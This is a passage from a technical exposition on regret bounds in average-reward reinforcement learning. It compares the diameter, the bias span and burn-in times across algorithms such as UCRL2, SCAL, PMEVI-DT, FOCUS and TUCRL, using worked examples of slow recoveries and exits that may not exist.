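For D = 10, S = A = 2 and δ = 0.05, κ is about 138 and the requirement is 3 × 10^53 steps, while UCRL2's bound is informative after 18 million. Strictly, the corollary applies only when S, A and D are each at least 20. With all three at 20, the requirement is 2 × 10^73 steps, compared with about 10^11 for UCRL2. Because the expression contains D^24, increasing D from 20 to one million raises the requirement to about 10^187 steps.

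The eighth power comes from a preliminary stage. Zhang and Ji's main method needs an upper limit on the bias span, which is the most that one starting state can be worth over another. Without this limit, the algorithm first estimates the travel times between states, using T^(1/4) steps for each pair. The proof needs each estimate to be within one step of the truth. The possible error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, or T^(1/8), so T must be at least the eighth power of the expression in brackets.

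This condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that a learner has to wait that long. A more careful proof or a different way to estimate travel times might greatly reduce the burn-in. As it stands, the result settles how fast regret must grow with T in the worst case but does not help predict performance over any lifetime. Zhang and Ji also acknowledge that their algorithm is hard to run efficiently, because choosing a policy requires solving a difficult optimization problem.

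### From linear to logarithmic regret

√T is the right rate when the MDP may depend on T, as it does in the lower bound. In a fixed MDP, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. Fruit and colleagues combine three limits on UCRL2's expected regret, each of which is the smallest over a different range of T:

- at first, T itself, because the learner can't lose more than one unit per step
- later, a constant times D√(ΓSAT), multiplied by the square root of a logarithm
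- finally, a constant times D²ΓSA·log(T)/g, plus a term that doesn't depend on T

Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, so it is at most S. The gap g is the difference between the optimal gain and the next-best gain of any policy.

The first range ends after about D²ΓSA steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the million-step pit this is 8 × 10^12 steps, or about 250,000 years. The constants and logarithms multiply it by about 50,000, giving the 13 billion years in the table. Fruit and colleagues call a learner efficient if the time before its regret becomes sublinear grows only polynomially with quantities such as S, A and D. UCRL2 is efficient in this sense, since D² is a polynomial. The definition helps exclude algorithms that need exponentially many steps, but it doesn't help us judge whether a learner will do well within a century.

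The second and third limits are equal when T is about D²ΓSA/g², which is where the square-root range ends. In the pit, g is almost 1/2 because a policy of always testing earns almost nothing, so the range ends at about four times the T at which it began. If the two best policies were nearly tied, differing by 0.001 per step, the range would last until a million times that T. A large diameter instead delays the start of the range.

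These limits apply to UCRL2, and another learner might have a smaller constant in front of log(T). *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) describes an algorithm that achieves the best possible constant, K(M), in every communicating MDP M. The algorithm's expected regret is K(M)·log(T) plus terms that grow more slowly than log(T). Boone and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard had already shown that no learner can improve on K(M) if it also does reasonably well in all other MDPs.

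K(M) is the least reward a learner must give up to rule out every "confusing" model. A model is confusing if it matches M on the state-action pairs that an optimal policy keeps returning to but has different optimal policies. In the pit example, a learner that always stays in G can't rule out a model in which "test" gives a reward of 0.85 and leads to P only once in 1.5 million tries. In that model, testing is slightly better than staying.

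A single fall is strong evidence against this model, because a fall is certain in the pit and has less than a one-in-a-million chance in the model. To keep regret logarithmic, the learner has to reject such models at odds of about T to one. Each fall contributes odds of roughly D to one, so the learner needs about log(T)/log(D) falls. Each fall adds about D/2 to the regret, so K(M) is roughly D/(2·log(D)), or 36,000 for the million-step pit. By this estimate, an ideal learner would fall about three times in 13 billion years, while UCRL2 would fall more than 300 times. Much of UCRL2's loss in the pit therefore comes from its wide margins of error, which don't account for how unlikely a fall would be in the models they still allow.

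Boone's theorem doesn't guarantee so few falls over any particular lifetime, though, because the terms that grow more slowly than log(T) could be far larger than K(M)·log(T) for any T of practical interest. His algorithm also assumes that the learner can solve certain optimization problems instantly, although some are NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method for them is known.

K(M) can also jump when M changes very slightly. In Boone's two-state example, K(M) is about 1.1 when two ways of behaving are exactly tied. If one is better by a small amount θ, K(M) is about 1/(2θ), so a difference of 0.001 raises it to about 500. A learner can't tell the two versions apart until it has collected a lot of data. K(M), like the gain, can therefore depend on details that barely affect the reward a learner collects in a realistic lifetime.

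## A slow return that costs little per step: the one-way diameter and the bias span

A slow recovery causes large regret only if the agent collects much less reward per step while it recovers. Bartlett and Tewari illustrate this with a two-state MDP. State 1 gives a reward of 1−α at every step, and one of its actions moves the agent to state 2 with probability ε. State 2 gives a reward of 1, and the agent cannot leave it. The optimal gain is 1. An agent that starts in state 1 takes 1/ε steps on average to leave and loses α at each step, for an average total loss of α/ε.

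This total is the bias span of the MDP. The one-way diameter, which is the longest expected time the fastest policy needs to reach the best state, is 1/ε. The ordinary diameter is infinite because the agent can't go back to state 1. If ε is one in a million, the three measures are:

| α | Reward per step in state 1 | Diameter | One-way diameter | Bias span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
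| 0.001 | 0.999 | infinite | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | infinite | 1,000,000 | 1 |

At one step per second, the agent waits 11.6 days on average in every row. In the first row it earns nothing during that time, while in the last row it loses as much reward over the whole wait as it would in a single wasted step.

### Why the span is never larger than the diameter

Let V_n(s) be the most reward an agent can expect in n steps if it starts in state s. In a weakly communicating MDP, each extra step eventually adds about the same amount, the optimal gain g, whatever the starting state. For states X and Y, V_n(Y) − V_n(X) therefore usually settles at a fixed number as n grows. The bias h assigns a value to each state so that h(Y) − h(X) equals this number. Only differences matter, so we can set the bias of the best state to 0. The bias span is the highest bias minus the lowest.

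In every state, the gain plus the state's bias equals the reward of the best action plus the average bias of the next state. In state 1 of the example, this gives 1 + h(1) = (1−α) + (1−ε)·h(1) + ε·0, so h(1) = −α/ε.

Bartlett and Tewari prove that the span is at most the one-way diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Like UCRL2's proof, theirs starts from an agent that travels from X to Y and then follows the best plan from there:

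1. If the trip takes τ steps, n−τ steps remain when the agent reaches Y, so V_n(X) is at least the average of V_(n−τ)(Y).
2. V_n(Y) − V_n(X) is therefore at most the average of V_n(Y) − V_(n−τ)(Y), which is the value of having τ more steps in Y.
3. When n is large, τ more steps are worth gτ. So h(Y) − h(X) is at most g times the expected travel time.
4. If Y is the best state, X is the worst and the agent takes the fastest route, this says that the span is at most g times the one-way diameter. Since g is at most 1, the span is at most the one-way diameter.
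5. The diameter is the slowest trip to any destination, and the one-way diameter considers only one destination, so it can't be larger.

In MDPs that run in cycles, the differences in the first definition may oscillate forever. Bartlett and Tewari handle such MDPs by making the agent stay in its current state with some probability at every step, which leaves the bias unchanged.

The span can be far below the one-way diameter because the first step of the proof leaves out any reward the agent earns on the way. The pit gives no reward, so the span there equals its upper bound of 1/(2ε), the optimal gain of 1/2 times the one-way diameter of 1/ε. With ε at one in a million, the span is 500,000, which is also the average reward lost in a fall. If the pit gave 0.49 per step instead of 0, the span would be only 10,000, with the same diameter and one-way diameter.

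The one-way diameter and the bias span also differ between the two versions of the workshop example, which both had a diameter of 1,000. If the move from the better workshop to the worse one is unreliable, the one-way diameter is 1 and the span is 0.8. If the move to the better workshop is unreliable, the one-way diameter is 1,000 and the span is 800.

### What changes when the span replaces the diameter

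UCRL2's proof uses D to bound how much more one state can be worth than another. REGAL.C, one of Bartlett and Tewari's algorithms, uses a bound H on the span instead. It works like UCRL2 but considers only plausible MDPs with a span of at most H. If H is at least the true span, its regret is at most a constant times HS√(AT·log(AT/δ)) with probability at least 1−δ.

The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so for a rough idea of the effect, we can put the span in place of D in UCRL2's formula, with S = A = 2, δ = 0.05 and one step per second. For Bartlett and Tewari's example, the formula falls below T after 13 billion years if α is 1, after 8,600 years if α is 0.001, and after 38 hours if α is 0.000001. For the million-step pit, replacing D with the span shortens this time only from 13 billion years to 3 billion.

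These shorter waits don't mean that the learner finds state 2 any sooner. An agent that never leaves state 1 loses αT, so a bound shows that the learner does better than this only once the bound is below αT. The span is α/ε, so α cancels out of that condition, and the formula takes 13 billion years to fall below αT whatever α is. A small span guarantees that the learner loses little compared with everything it could earn, but in this example it would lose little even if it never left state 1.

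### Learners that need a limit on the span

The original REGAL algorithm penalizes the span rather than setting a fixed limit on it. It scores each plausible MDP by its gain minus a penalty proportional to its span, and picks the MDP with the highest score. But the right size for the penalty depends on how often the learner will take each action in the coming episode, which it can't know in advance. Bartlett and Tewari designed REGAL.D to solve this by guessing the length of the episode and doubling the guess when it proved too short. They gave a regret bound for it that required no knowledge of the span, but the proof contained a flaw. Later surveys list REGAL among the algorithms that need to know the span.

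Nobody has found a practical way to run REGAL.C. Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that its search for the best plausible MDP may not have a well-defined answer. Their own algorithm, SCAL, limits the span of policies instead of MDPs. It calculates the value of each state in repeated rounds, as UCRL2 does, but after each round it lowers any value more than c above the minimum to exactly c above it. SCAL's regret is at most a constant times max(1, c)·√(ΓSAT·log(T/δ)), where Γ is again the largest number of states that can follow one action.

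Their main experiment shows how a large diameter can hurt a learner even when it is harmless to an agent that knows the environment. One state is not worth reaching, and each attempt to reach it succeeds with a probability of only about δ. The diameter is about 1/δ, but the span is about 1. UCRL has so little data on this state that it can't rule out a high reward there, so it keeps choosing an action that might lead to it. After 25 million steps, its regret was roughly proportional to 1/δ. SCAL did much better because its limit on the span also limits how valuable an unexplored state could be. When δ was zero, UCRL kept trying to reach the unreachable state and its regret grew linearly, while SCAL soon found the best policy.

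SCAL has no such guarantee if c is smaller than the true span. Another example from Fruit and colleagues has one state where staying gives a reward of 1/2 and another where staying gives 1, with a reward of 0 for moving between them. The best policy moves to the second state and stays there, with a gain of 1 and a span of 1. If the designer sets c to 0.75, that rules out this policy. The best policy still allowed leaves the better state with probability 1/7 at each step and has a gain of only 0.75, so the learner would lose a quarter of its reward forever.

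A designer can avoid this by choosing a large limit, but that weakens the bound. To choose a good limit for the pit, the designer must know roughly how slow the exit is, which is often uncertain.

### PMEVI-DT: no prior knowledge, but a long wait

In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, Boone and Zhang (2024) removed the need for this knowledge. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, estimates the difference in bias between two states by comparing the reward the learner collects on each trip between them with its average reward over the whole run. The estimates become accurate if the learner makes many trips and has low regret, because low regret means it is taking good routes. PMEVI-DT uses them to rule out plausible MDPs in which some states are worth too much.

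It also needs some initial limit on the span, and uses T^(1/5). The theorem therefore applies only if T is at least the fifth power of the span. From then on, for any c that is at least the span and at most T^(1/5), the regret is at most a constant times

√(cSAT·log(SAT/δ)) + c·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20)·log²(SAT/δ)

The first term matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. The condition on T requires at least 100,000 steps for a span of 10, 10^15 steps (32 million years at one step per second) for a span of 1,000, and 3 × 10^28 steps for the million-step pit. UCRL2's much weaker bound becomes informative for the pit after 4 × 10^17 steps, about 80 billion times sooner.

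The second term also remains important for a very long time, because T^(9/20) grows almost as fast as √T. If we ignore logarithms and set S = A = 2 and the span to 1, the first term exceeds the second only after about 10^18 steps.

Boone and Zhang's experiments reflect this. They used RiverSwim, a standard test in which the learner must move along a chain of states against a current. Without prior information, PMEVI-DT and its variants did almost exactly as well as the older methods they were based on. Most of the regret came early, before the learner had enough data to estimate differences in bias. Giving the learner a lower bound in advance on how much more each state was worth than the one before sharply reduced this early regret.

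### A disputed lower bound

PMEVI-DT's bound is also relevant to an older, disputed lower bound. Bartlett and Tewari had claimed that, for any learner, there is an MDP with a one-way diameter of at most d where regret is at least a constant times d√(SAT) for every T above SA. If they were right, no learner could achieve regret that grows with only the square root of the span.

Their argument uses a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0. One action in the rewarding state is slightly less likely than the others to drop the agent into the other state, and getting back takes d steps on average. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the proof sketch counts some of the regret twice. It counts the future loss from a bad action at every step, even though it has already counted the losses for the roughly d steps after a drop. When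 they worked through the standard argument, they could prove a lower bound of only √(dSAT). They proposed treating the original claim as a conjecture, and thought it was probably false.

A simple check supports them. At T = 2SA, the claimed regret is a constant times 1.4·d·SA, which exceeds T if d is large enough. No learner can lose more than T, so the claim can't hold for every T above SA. It also fails for very large T by PMEVI-DT's bound, since the span is at most the one-way diameter.

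### What it costs not to know the span

In their 2026 paper, Zamir and colleagues greatly reduced the burn-in, which they define as the number of steps before regret is within constants and logarithms of the best possible rate, √(span × SAT). Their algorithm FOCUS cuts off high values as SCAL does, but it uses narrower margins of error. If the learner knows the span, the burn-in is about span × S³A. If it doesn't, the burn-in is about span² × S³A, compared with span^10 × S^40·A^20 for PMEVI-DT. With S = A = 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give the following numbers of steps:

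| Bias span | PMEVI-DT | FOCUS, span unknown | FOCUS, span known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^18 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10^48 | 16 million | 16,000 |
| 500,000 (the pit) | 10^75 | 4 × 10^12 | 8 million |

At one step per second, knowing the span reduces the figure for the pit from 127,000 years to three months. The constants and logarithms could make both figures much larger.

Zamir and colleagues also proved that a learner without this knowledge can't avoid the square. They compare two environments that start in the same state. Staying there gives a reward of 1/2, while trying to leave gives 0 and succeeds with probability 1/B. Success leads to a second state with a reward of 1. In the first environment the agent can stay in that second state forever, so leaving is worthwhile and the span is B. In the second environment it always returns to the starting state after one step, so leaving isn't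 worthwhile and the span is 1/2.

The learner can't tell the environments apart until it reaches the second state. This takes about B attempts, and in the second environment the learner loses about B/2 making them. To lose no more than about √T there, it can make only about √T attempts. When B is much larger than √T, it will usually stop before reaching the second state, and it then loses about T/2 in the first environment. It can do well in both only if T is at least about B², the square of the larger span. A learner that knows the span is at most 1/2 can rule out the first environment without making any attempts.

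Even a learner that knows the span cannot, in general, avoid a burn-in proportional to it. Zamir and colleagues show that for any learner, there is an MDP with diameter at most D on which its expected regret is at least T/4 for every T up to DSA/32. The span of this MDP is about as large as its diameter.

### Counting only the uncertainty the learner meets

FOCUS also has a bound that can be far below √(span × SAT) in easy environments. For each step the learner takes, we can calculate the variance of the value of the next state, which is zero if the action always leads to the same place. Let Var be the sum of these variances over all T steps. If the learner knows the span, its regret is at most about

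√(SA × Var) + Γ × span × SA

up to constants and logarithms. In a deterministic MDP, Var is zero and the bound hardly grows with T.

The only uncertainty in the pit is when the agent gets out. A step in G adds nothing to Var, whichever action the learner takes. A step in P adds about ε × (1/(2ε))², or 250,000 if ε is one in a million. If the learner spends n steps in P, its regret is exactly n/2, and the first term of the bound is √(4 × 250,000 × n), or 1,000√n. The second term is about 8 million if we use twice the span, as the theorem does. So n/2 is at most 1,000√n + 8 million, and the regret is therefore at most about 13 million, however large T is.

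The hidden constants and logarithms might raise this figure by several orders of magnitude. FOCUS is also given the rewards in advance, so unlike UCRL2 it never treats the reward for "test" as possibly above 1/2. Still, unlike UCRL2's bound, this one has no term for errors made while the learner is safely in G. But if FOCUS isn't given the span, the best bound Zamir and colleagues prove for it again includes a term proportional to √T.

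### An experiment with the span held at zero

If the span determines regret, then regret should stop growing with D when the span is fixed. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in MDPs with six states, three actions and a span of zero. A span of zero means that every state is equally good to start in. The learner still has to find the best action in each state, so its regret isn't zero. They ran each learner 12 times for 20,000 steps at each of four diameters:

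| Diameter | Learner given the span | Learner given the diameter | UCRL2-style learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 2,003 | 2,003 | 2,020 |
| 10 | 2,514 | 2,518 | 1,978 |
| 16.7 | 2,088 | 2,032 | 2,046 |
| 25 | 2,088 | 2,066 | 2,128 |

For the learner given the span, the estimated change in regret per unit of diameter was −5.9, with a 95% interval of ±17. Even at the top of this interval, regret would rise by about 10% as the diameter quadrupled, whereas growth in proportion to √D would have doubled it.

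But the other two learners, which used the diameter, showed no clear growth either, so the result doesn't show that knowing the span made a difference. It suggests that these particular environments don't become harder as D rises from 6 to 25, a tiny range compared with a diameter of a million. Shihab and colleagues also note that they used a simplified planner, not SCAL or PMEVI-DT.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the supplied limit matters. It kept the diameter at 27.3 and changed the rewards so that the span fell from about 11 to about 2. A learner that used the diameter as its limit had 1.77 times the regret of one that used the true span when the span was about 11, and 2.62 times when it was about 2. Setting the limit too high therefore increased regret, but by a smaller factor than the limit exceeded the span.

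### The transient-time parameter

The span works less well when an MDP has several separate regions with different gains. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, study such environments with a learner that can use a simulator to sample the outcome of any action in any state, so it can never get stuck. In a weakly communicating MDP, the learner needs about SA × span/η² samples to find a policy whose gain is within η of the best. In general MDPs, it needs about SA × (B + span)/η², where B is a new transient-time parameter.

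Under a fixed policy, a state is transient if the agent eventually leaves it for good. B is the longest expected time an agent can spend in transient states, over all policies and starting states. To see why B matters, suppose that an agent leaves a state only once in a million steps, and then goes to either heaven or hell. If the state's reward per step equals what the agent can expect afterwards, waiting loses no expected reward and adds nothing to the span. But to estimate the odds of heaven, the learner has to observe many exits, and each one takes about a million samples.

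In the pit, a policy of always staying in G makes P transient, and an agent that starts in P needs 1/ε steps to leave it. So B is 1/ε, the same as the diameter. It would still be 1/ε if the pit gave 0.49 per step, because B doesn't depend on reward. In Bartlett and Tewari's example B is also 1/ε, whatever α is, though Zurek and Chen don't need B there because that MDP is weakly communicating.

If the exit from the pit disappears, B drops to 1. The agent then never leaves P, so P is no longer transient, and the longest wait is the single step from G to P under a policy of always testing. The span drops to 0, because the agent's reward in P is now measured against P's own gain of 0 instead of 1/2. B + span is 1.5 million for a million-step pit but 1 for a true trap. The lower value makes sense for a learner with a simulator, which needs only one sample to see that "test" leads to P. But the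 sum is useless as a measure of how bad a fall would be for an agent that cannot restart.

### What the span leaves out

The span depends on the worst state even if the agent never visits it. Suppose the robot from the earlier example needs a million steps on average to get out of its crate and earns nothing until it does. The span is about 800,000. It is the same for a robot that starts outside the crate, even though no action can put it back in. The variance term in FOCUS's bound counts only the steps the learner takes, but the bound's second term still contains the full span.

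The span is also calculated for an agent that already knows the best way out. If only one of a pit's thousand actions leads back to G, but does so immediately, an agent that knows which action to take loses just 1/2, and the span is 1/2. A learner that tries the actions one by one needs about 500 steps on average the first time it falls in. The span leaves out this search, which the regret bounds account for through the number of actions, A.

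## An exit that may not exist: telling a very slow recovery from none

An agent that has spent a month in a pit may be unable to tell whether the exit is slow or doesn't exist. It faces the same question in a safe state if a better one might lie behind a passage that has never opened. Fruit and colleagues study this problem in a family of two-state environments, with one environment M_ε for each value of ε from 0 to 1. The agent starts in state x, where it has two actions:

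- d gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps the agent in x
- b gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to state y with probability ε

In y, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 per step or go back to x for a reward of 0. It knows everything about the environment except ε.

If ε is positive, the best policy is to choose b until it works and then stay in y, which has a gain of 1. If ε is zero, nothing leads from x to y, so the best policy is always to choose d, which has a gain of 1/2. The benchmark for regret therefore drops by half at ε = 0, but until the agent reaches y, it sees the same things whatever ε is. If ε is one in a million, an agent that chooses b a thousand times has a 99.9% chance of seeing what it would see if ε were zero.

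To see the passage open at least once with 95% probability, the agent has to make n attempts, where (1−ε)^n = 0.05. For small ε, n is about 3/ε. At one step per second, that takes 50 minutes if ε is one in a thousand, 35 days if it is one in a million and 95 years if it is one in a billion. Each failed attempt gives up the reward of 1/2 that d would have given, so 3 million failures give up 1.5 million in reward. After that many failures, the agent can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, but no number of failures proves that ε is zero.

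### Why the benchmark jumps

Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv, in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes*, distinguish two kinds of small change to a model. The effect of a regular perturbation fades as the change shrinks to zero, while a singular perturbation has a large effect however small it is. In their example, which they credit to Schweitzer, a process switches between two states with probability ε/2 at each step. For any positive ε, it spends half its time in each state in the long run, wherever it starts, but at ε = 0 it never leaves its starting state. The matrix of long-run shares has rank 1 for every positive ε and rank 2 at zero, because the rank equals the number of separate regions in which the process can stay forever.

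The x–y family has the same discontinuity at ε = 0. In the long run, an agent that always chooses b in x and always stays in y spends all its time in y if ε is positive and none if ε is zero.

In practice, ε may be the statistical error in a model estimated from data. More observations shrink this error, which makes the model's long-run predictions accurate if the perturbation is regular, but not in the x–y family. If an agent has seen a thousand failures and estimates ε as zero, that estimate may be wrong by only one in a million, but this small error makes its estimate of the optimal gain wrong by 1/2.

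Engineers meet such breaks in systems made of nearly independent parts, like hydroelectric dams or computer networks with job queues. Abbad and Filar (1991), in *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*, allow for weak links on two scales. Links with probabilities of order ε join regions into groups, and links with probabilities of order ε² join the groups. If ε is one in a thousand, an agent can move between regions in a group in thousands of steps but needs millions to reach another group. A test lasting a few thousand steps could therefore find many of the links within groups but miss those between them.

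Abbad and Filar solve a "limit" control problem, which approximates the perturbed problems for all small positive ε. Its solution can be very different from that of the problem with ε set to zero, which has no links. In the x–y family, the solution to the limit problem is to keep choosing b. This is right for an agent that lives forever. But if ε is one in a million and the agent has one day left, choosing b throughout earns about 3,600 on average, while choosing d earns 43,200.

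As with the pit, the jump comes from the infinite horizon. Suppose an agent knows ε and has T steps left. Each attempt gives up 1/2 for a chance ε of earning 1/2 more at every later step, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 1/ε steps remain. The best plan is to choose b until that point and then settle for d if the passage hasn't opened. If k = εT is the number of average waiting times left, the best average reward per step is 1/2 for k up to 1, and above that it is about

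1 − 1/k + e^(−(k−1)) / (2k)

If ε is one in a million and each step takes one second, this gives:

| Time left | k | Best possible average reward | Optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 0.1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 11.6 days | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 23 days | 2 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 116 days | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3.2 years | 100 | 0.99 | 1 |

For a fixed amount of time, the best possible average falls smoothly to 1/2 as ε shrinks to zero, with no jump there. As in the workshops, an agent can have regret even when it has nothing left to learn. Here the regret is half a million with 11.6 days left.

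Discounting also removes the jump. A discount factor γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ, and b is better than d exactly when ε is above that rate. At the threshold, the two actions are worth the same. The jump returns as γ approaches 1. In *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016), Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues proved that the step from discounted to average reward is a singular perturbation of the linear programs that solve the two problems, as Eitan Altman had conjectured in 2006.

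### Finding every slow exit has a price

A learner in the x–y family would ideally find the passage in a reasonable time whenever there is one, and waste few steps looking when there is none. Fruit and colleagues proved that it can't do both, if "reasonable" means polynomial in 1/ε and "few" means logarithmic in T. More precisely, for any positive constants C₁, C₂, α and β, no learning algorithm satisfies both of these conditions, even if it knows T in advance:

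- Efficiency: for every ε above zero, there is a time of at most C₁(1/ε)^α after which the expected regret in M_ε is always below T/6.
- Logarithmic regret: in M_0, the expected regret is at most C₂(log T)^β for all sufficiently large T.

The proof compares what the learner does when there is no passage with what it would have missed if there were one:

1. It is enough to consider learners that don't choose at random, since a random learner is a mixture of these. Until the learner reaches y, it sees the same things for every ε and so makes the same choices. Let N be the number of times it chooses b in T steps if the passage never opens.
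2. If ε is zero, each attempt costs 1/2 and the regret is exactly N/2.
3. If ε is 1/N, all N attempts fail with probability (1−1/N)^N, which is above 1/3 once N is at least 10. A learner that never reaches y loses at least T/2, so its expected regret is at least T/6.
4. An efficient learner must have a regret below T/6 once T reaches C₁N^α. To avoid a contradiction, N must be larger than (T/C₁)^(1/α). This is a power of T, and it eventually exceeds any power of log T. The regret of N/2 in M_0 therefore can't be logarithmic.

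Step 3 requires N to reach 10, which it eventually does because an efficient learner's N grows without limit. A learner that stopped after a fixed number of attempts would not be efficient if the passage were slow enough.

A learner can keep looking for a passage without losing much reward. UCRL2 is efficient with α = 2, for which the proof requires N to grow at least as fast as √T. Ignoring the constant, a learner that runs for a year at one step per second would make about 5,600 attempts. If there is no passage, it loses 2,800 of the 15.8 million in reward it could have collected, or less than 0.02%. A learner with logarithmic regret avoids most of this small loss but takes far longer to find slow passages. If it made 100·log(T) attempts, for example, it would need about 10^4343 steps to make a million attempts. Fruit and colleagues recommend giving up logarithmic regret in favour of efficiency,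 which seems clearly right.

But an efficient learner may still search far too little for its lifetime. Even if a passage exists, 5,600 attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each give the learner only a 0.6% chance of finding it within the year. Suppose it instead searches for up to 35 days, making up to 3 million attempts. If the passage exists, the learner earns about 29.9 million on average over the year, compared with 15.8 million from choosing d throughout. If there is no passage, it earns 1.5 million less than it would by choosing d throughout. The longer search is therefore worthwhile on average if the learner thinks such a passage is at least 10% likely to exist. That probability has to come from prior knowledge, because the growth rate of regret gives no information about it.

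Some kinds of prior knowledge avoid the conflict. The span is 1/ε when ε is positive. SCAL takes an upper limit on the span as an input, so it can ignore any passage too slow to fit that limit. Knowing that the environment is communicating also helps, because it rules out ε = 0. The learner can then choose b until it works, which gives an expected regret of 1/ε for any T. This is why the logarithmic regret that Boone proved for every communicating MDP doesn't contradict the impossibility result. For an agent with a deadline, however, knowing only that the environment is communicating can be harmful. If ε is 10^(−30), the passage exists, but an agent that keeps choosing b to reach it will almost certainly get no reward before the deadline.

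### TUCRL: ignore the passage, then reconsider

The tests of SCAL showed that UCRL2 keeps trying to reach a state that it can't reach. Standard tests with such states include Breakout and Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, and the designer usually allows every combination of position and velocity. But a car at the left edge of the track can't be moving right, because it would have had to gain that speed beyond the edge.

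A learner that ignores every state it hasn't visited might never find the good ones, so Fruit and colleagues' algorithm TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning) ignores them only some of the time. Suppose TUCRL has tried an action in some state N times after t steps. If N is greater than about √(t/(SA)), TUCRL assumes that the action never leads to an unvisited state. If N is smaller, TUCRL stays optimistic, as UCRL2 does. The threshold rises with t, so it eventually passes the count for an action that TUCRL has stopped trying, and TUCRL tries that action again.

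With two states and two actions, the threshold for b is √t/2, which is 500 after a million steps and 5,000 after 100 million. Each time TUCRL tries the passage again, it chooses b for a whole episode and roughly doubles its number of attempts, so the total stays between about √t/2 and √t. A million attempts take between 1 and 4 trillion steps, or 32,000 to 127,000 years at one step per second. This time grows with the square of 1/ε, so TUCRL is efficient in the sense of the impossibility result, but it wouldn't find a one-in-a-million passage in any realistic lifetime.

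TUCRL's regret is at most a constant times

D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T·log(SAT/δ)) + D_C²·S³·A·log²(SAT/δ)

where S_C, D_C and Γ_C are the values of S, D and Γ for the communicating region in which the learner starts. Unreachable states no longer make the bound infinite. A slow passage still counts in full, though, if it exists. For the million-step pit, with the constant from the proof and δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds T for about 670 billion years. That is some 50 times longer than UCRL2's bound takes to become informative, and it is the price of a guarantee that doesn't assume the environment is communicating.

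Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on a simulated taxi that picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. The standard version has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of them can't be reached from any permitted start. With all 500 states in the model, UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned a good policy. Without the 100 unreachable states, the two did about equally well, though TUCRL had slightly higher regret early on. With the unreachable states included, SCAL did better than TUCRL because it limits the span.

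Another experiment used the three-state environment from earlier tests of SCAL, in which one state can be made unreachable so that the diameter is infinite. With that state unreachable, SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically, while TUCRL's grew roughly like √T, with jumps that came further and further apart. Between jumps, TUCRL ignored the unreachable state and followed a good policy. At each jump, it spent a whole episode trying to reach that state, as the impossibility result implies an efficient learner must. When the state was reachable with a probability of 0.005, TUCRL had less regret than UCRL. Its limited exploration happened to help because the state was not worth reaching.

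In these experiments, Fruit and colleagues reduced the margins of error to 1% of their theoretical size for the taxi and 5% for the three-state environment. The results show the method can work with much narrower margins than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't cover those versions.

### Can an agent measure its own recoverability?

If an agent could estimate the span or the diameter of its environment, it might not need to know in advance how slow recovery is. But Tuynman and colleagues proved that no number of samples that depends only on S, A, the span, and the required accuracy and confidence is enough to estimate the span, even for a learner with a simulator.

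Their example has three states and two actions. Staying in state 1 gives a reward of 1/2. Staying in state 2 gives 0 or 1 at random, with an average of R. An agent in state 2 or 3 can move to state 1 in one step. To get from state 1 to state 2, it has to go to state 3 first, where each attempt to reach state 2 succeeds with a small probability p. All moves give a reward of 0.

If R is 0.499, the best plan is to go to state 1 and stay there. State 1 is at most one step away from any state, so the span is 1/2. If R is 0.501, the best plan is to go to state 2. If p is one in a million, an agent in state 1 then needs about a million steps to get there, and the span is about 501,000. A learner needs roughly a million samples of the reward in state 2 to tell these two values of R apart, and about 10 billion to tell 0.49999 from 0.50001. The number of samples needed grows without limit as R approaches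 1/2, although S, A and the span of 1/2 stay the same.

The span is hardest to estimate here when the choice matters least per step. If R is 0.501, an agent that stays in state 1 forever loses only 0.001 per step. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, showed how to choose a good policy without estimating the span. Their learner uses a simulator to collect n samples for each state-action pair and builds a model from them. It then finds a good policy for each of several planning horizons between √n and n steps, calculates a lower bound on each policy's gain, and keeps the policy with the highest bound.

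This takes about SA × (span + 1)/η² samples to get within η of the optimal gain, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best method that is given the span. Zurek and Chen also describe a version that needs fewer samples when a nearly optimal policy has a much smaller span, as in the example with R = 0.501. But the agent can't learn from either method how long it would take to recover from a mistake.

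The diameter is easier to estimate because it doesn't depend on rewards. In the three-state example it is about a million for either value of R. Tuynman and colleagues adapted a procedure that starts with a low guess for the diameter and improves it:

1. Sample every action in every state until the margin of error for the next state is below 1/(4 × the guess).
2. For each destination, calculate the travel times in the most favourable model that fits the data.
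3. If the longest of these times is above the guess, double the guess and return to the first step. Otherwise, stop and report a slightly increased version of the longest time.

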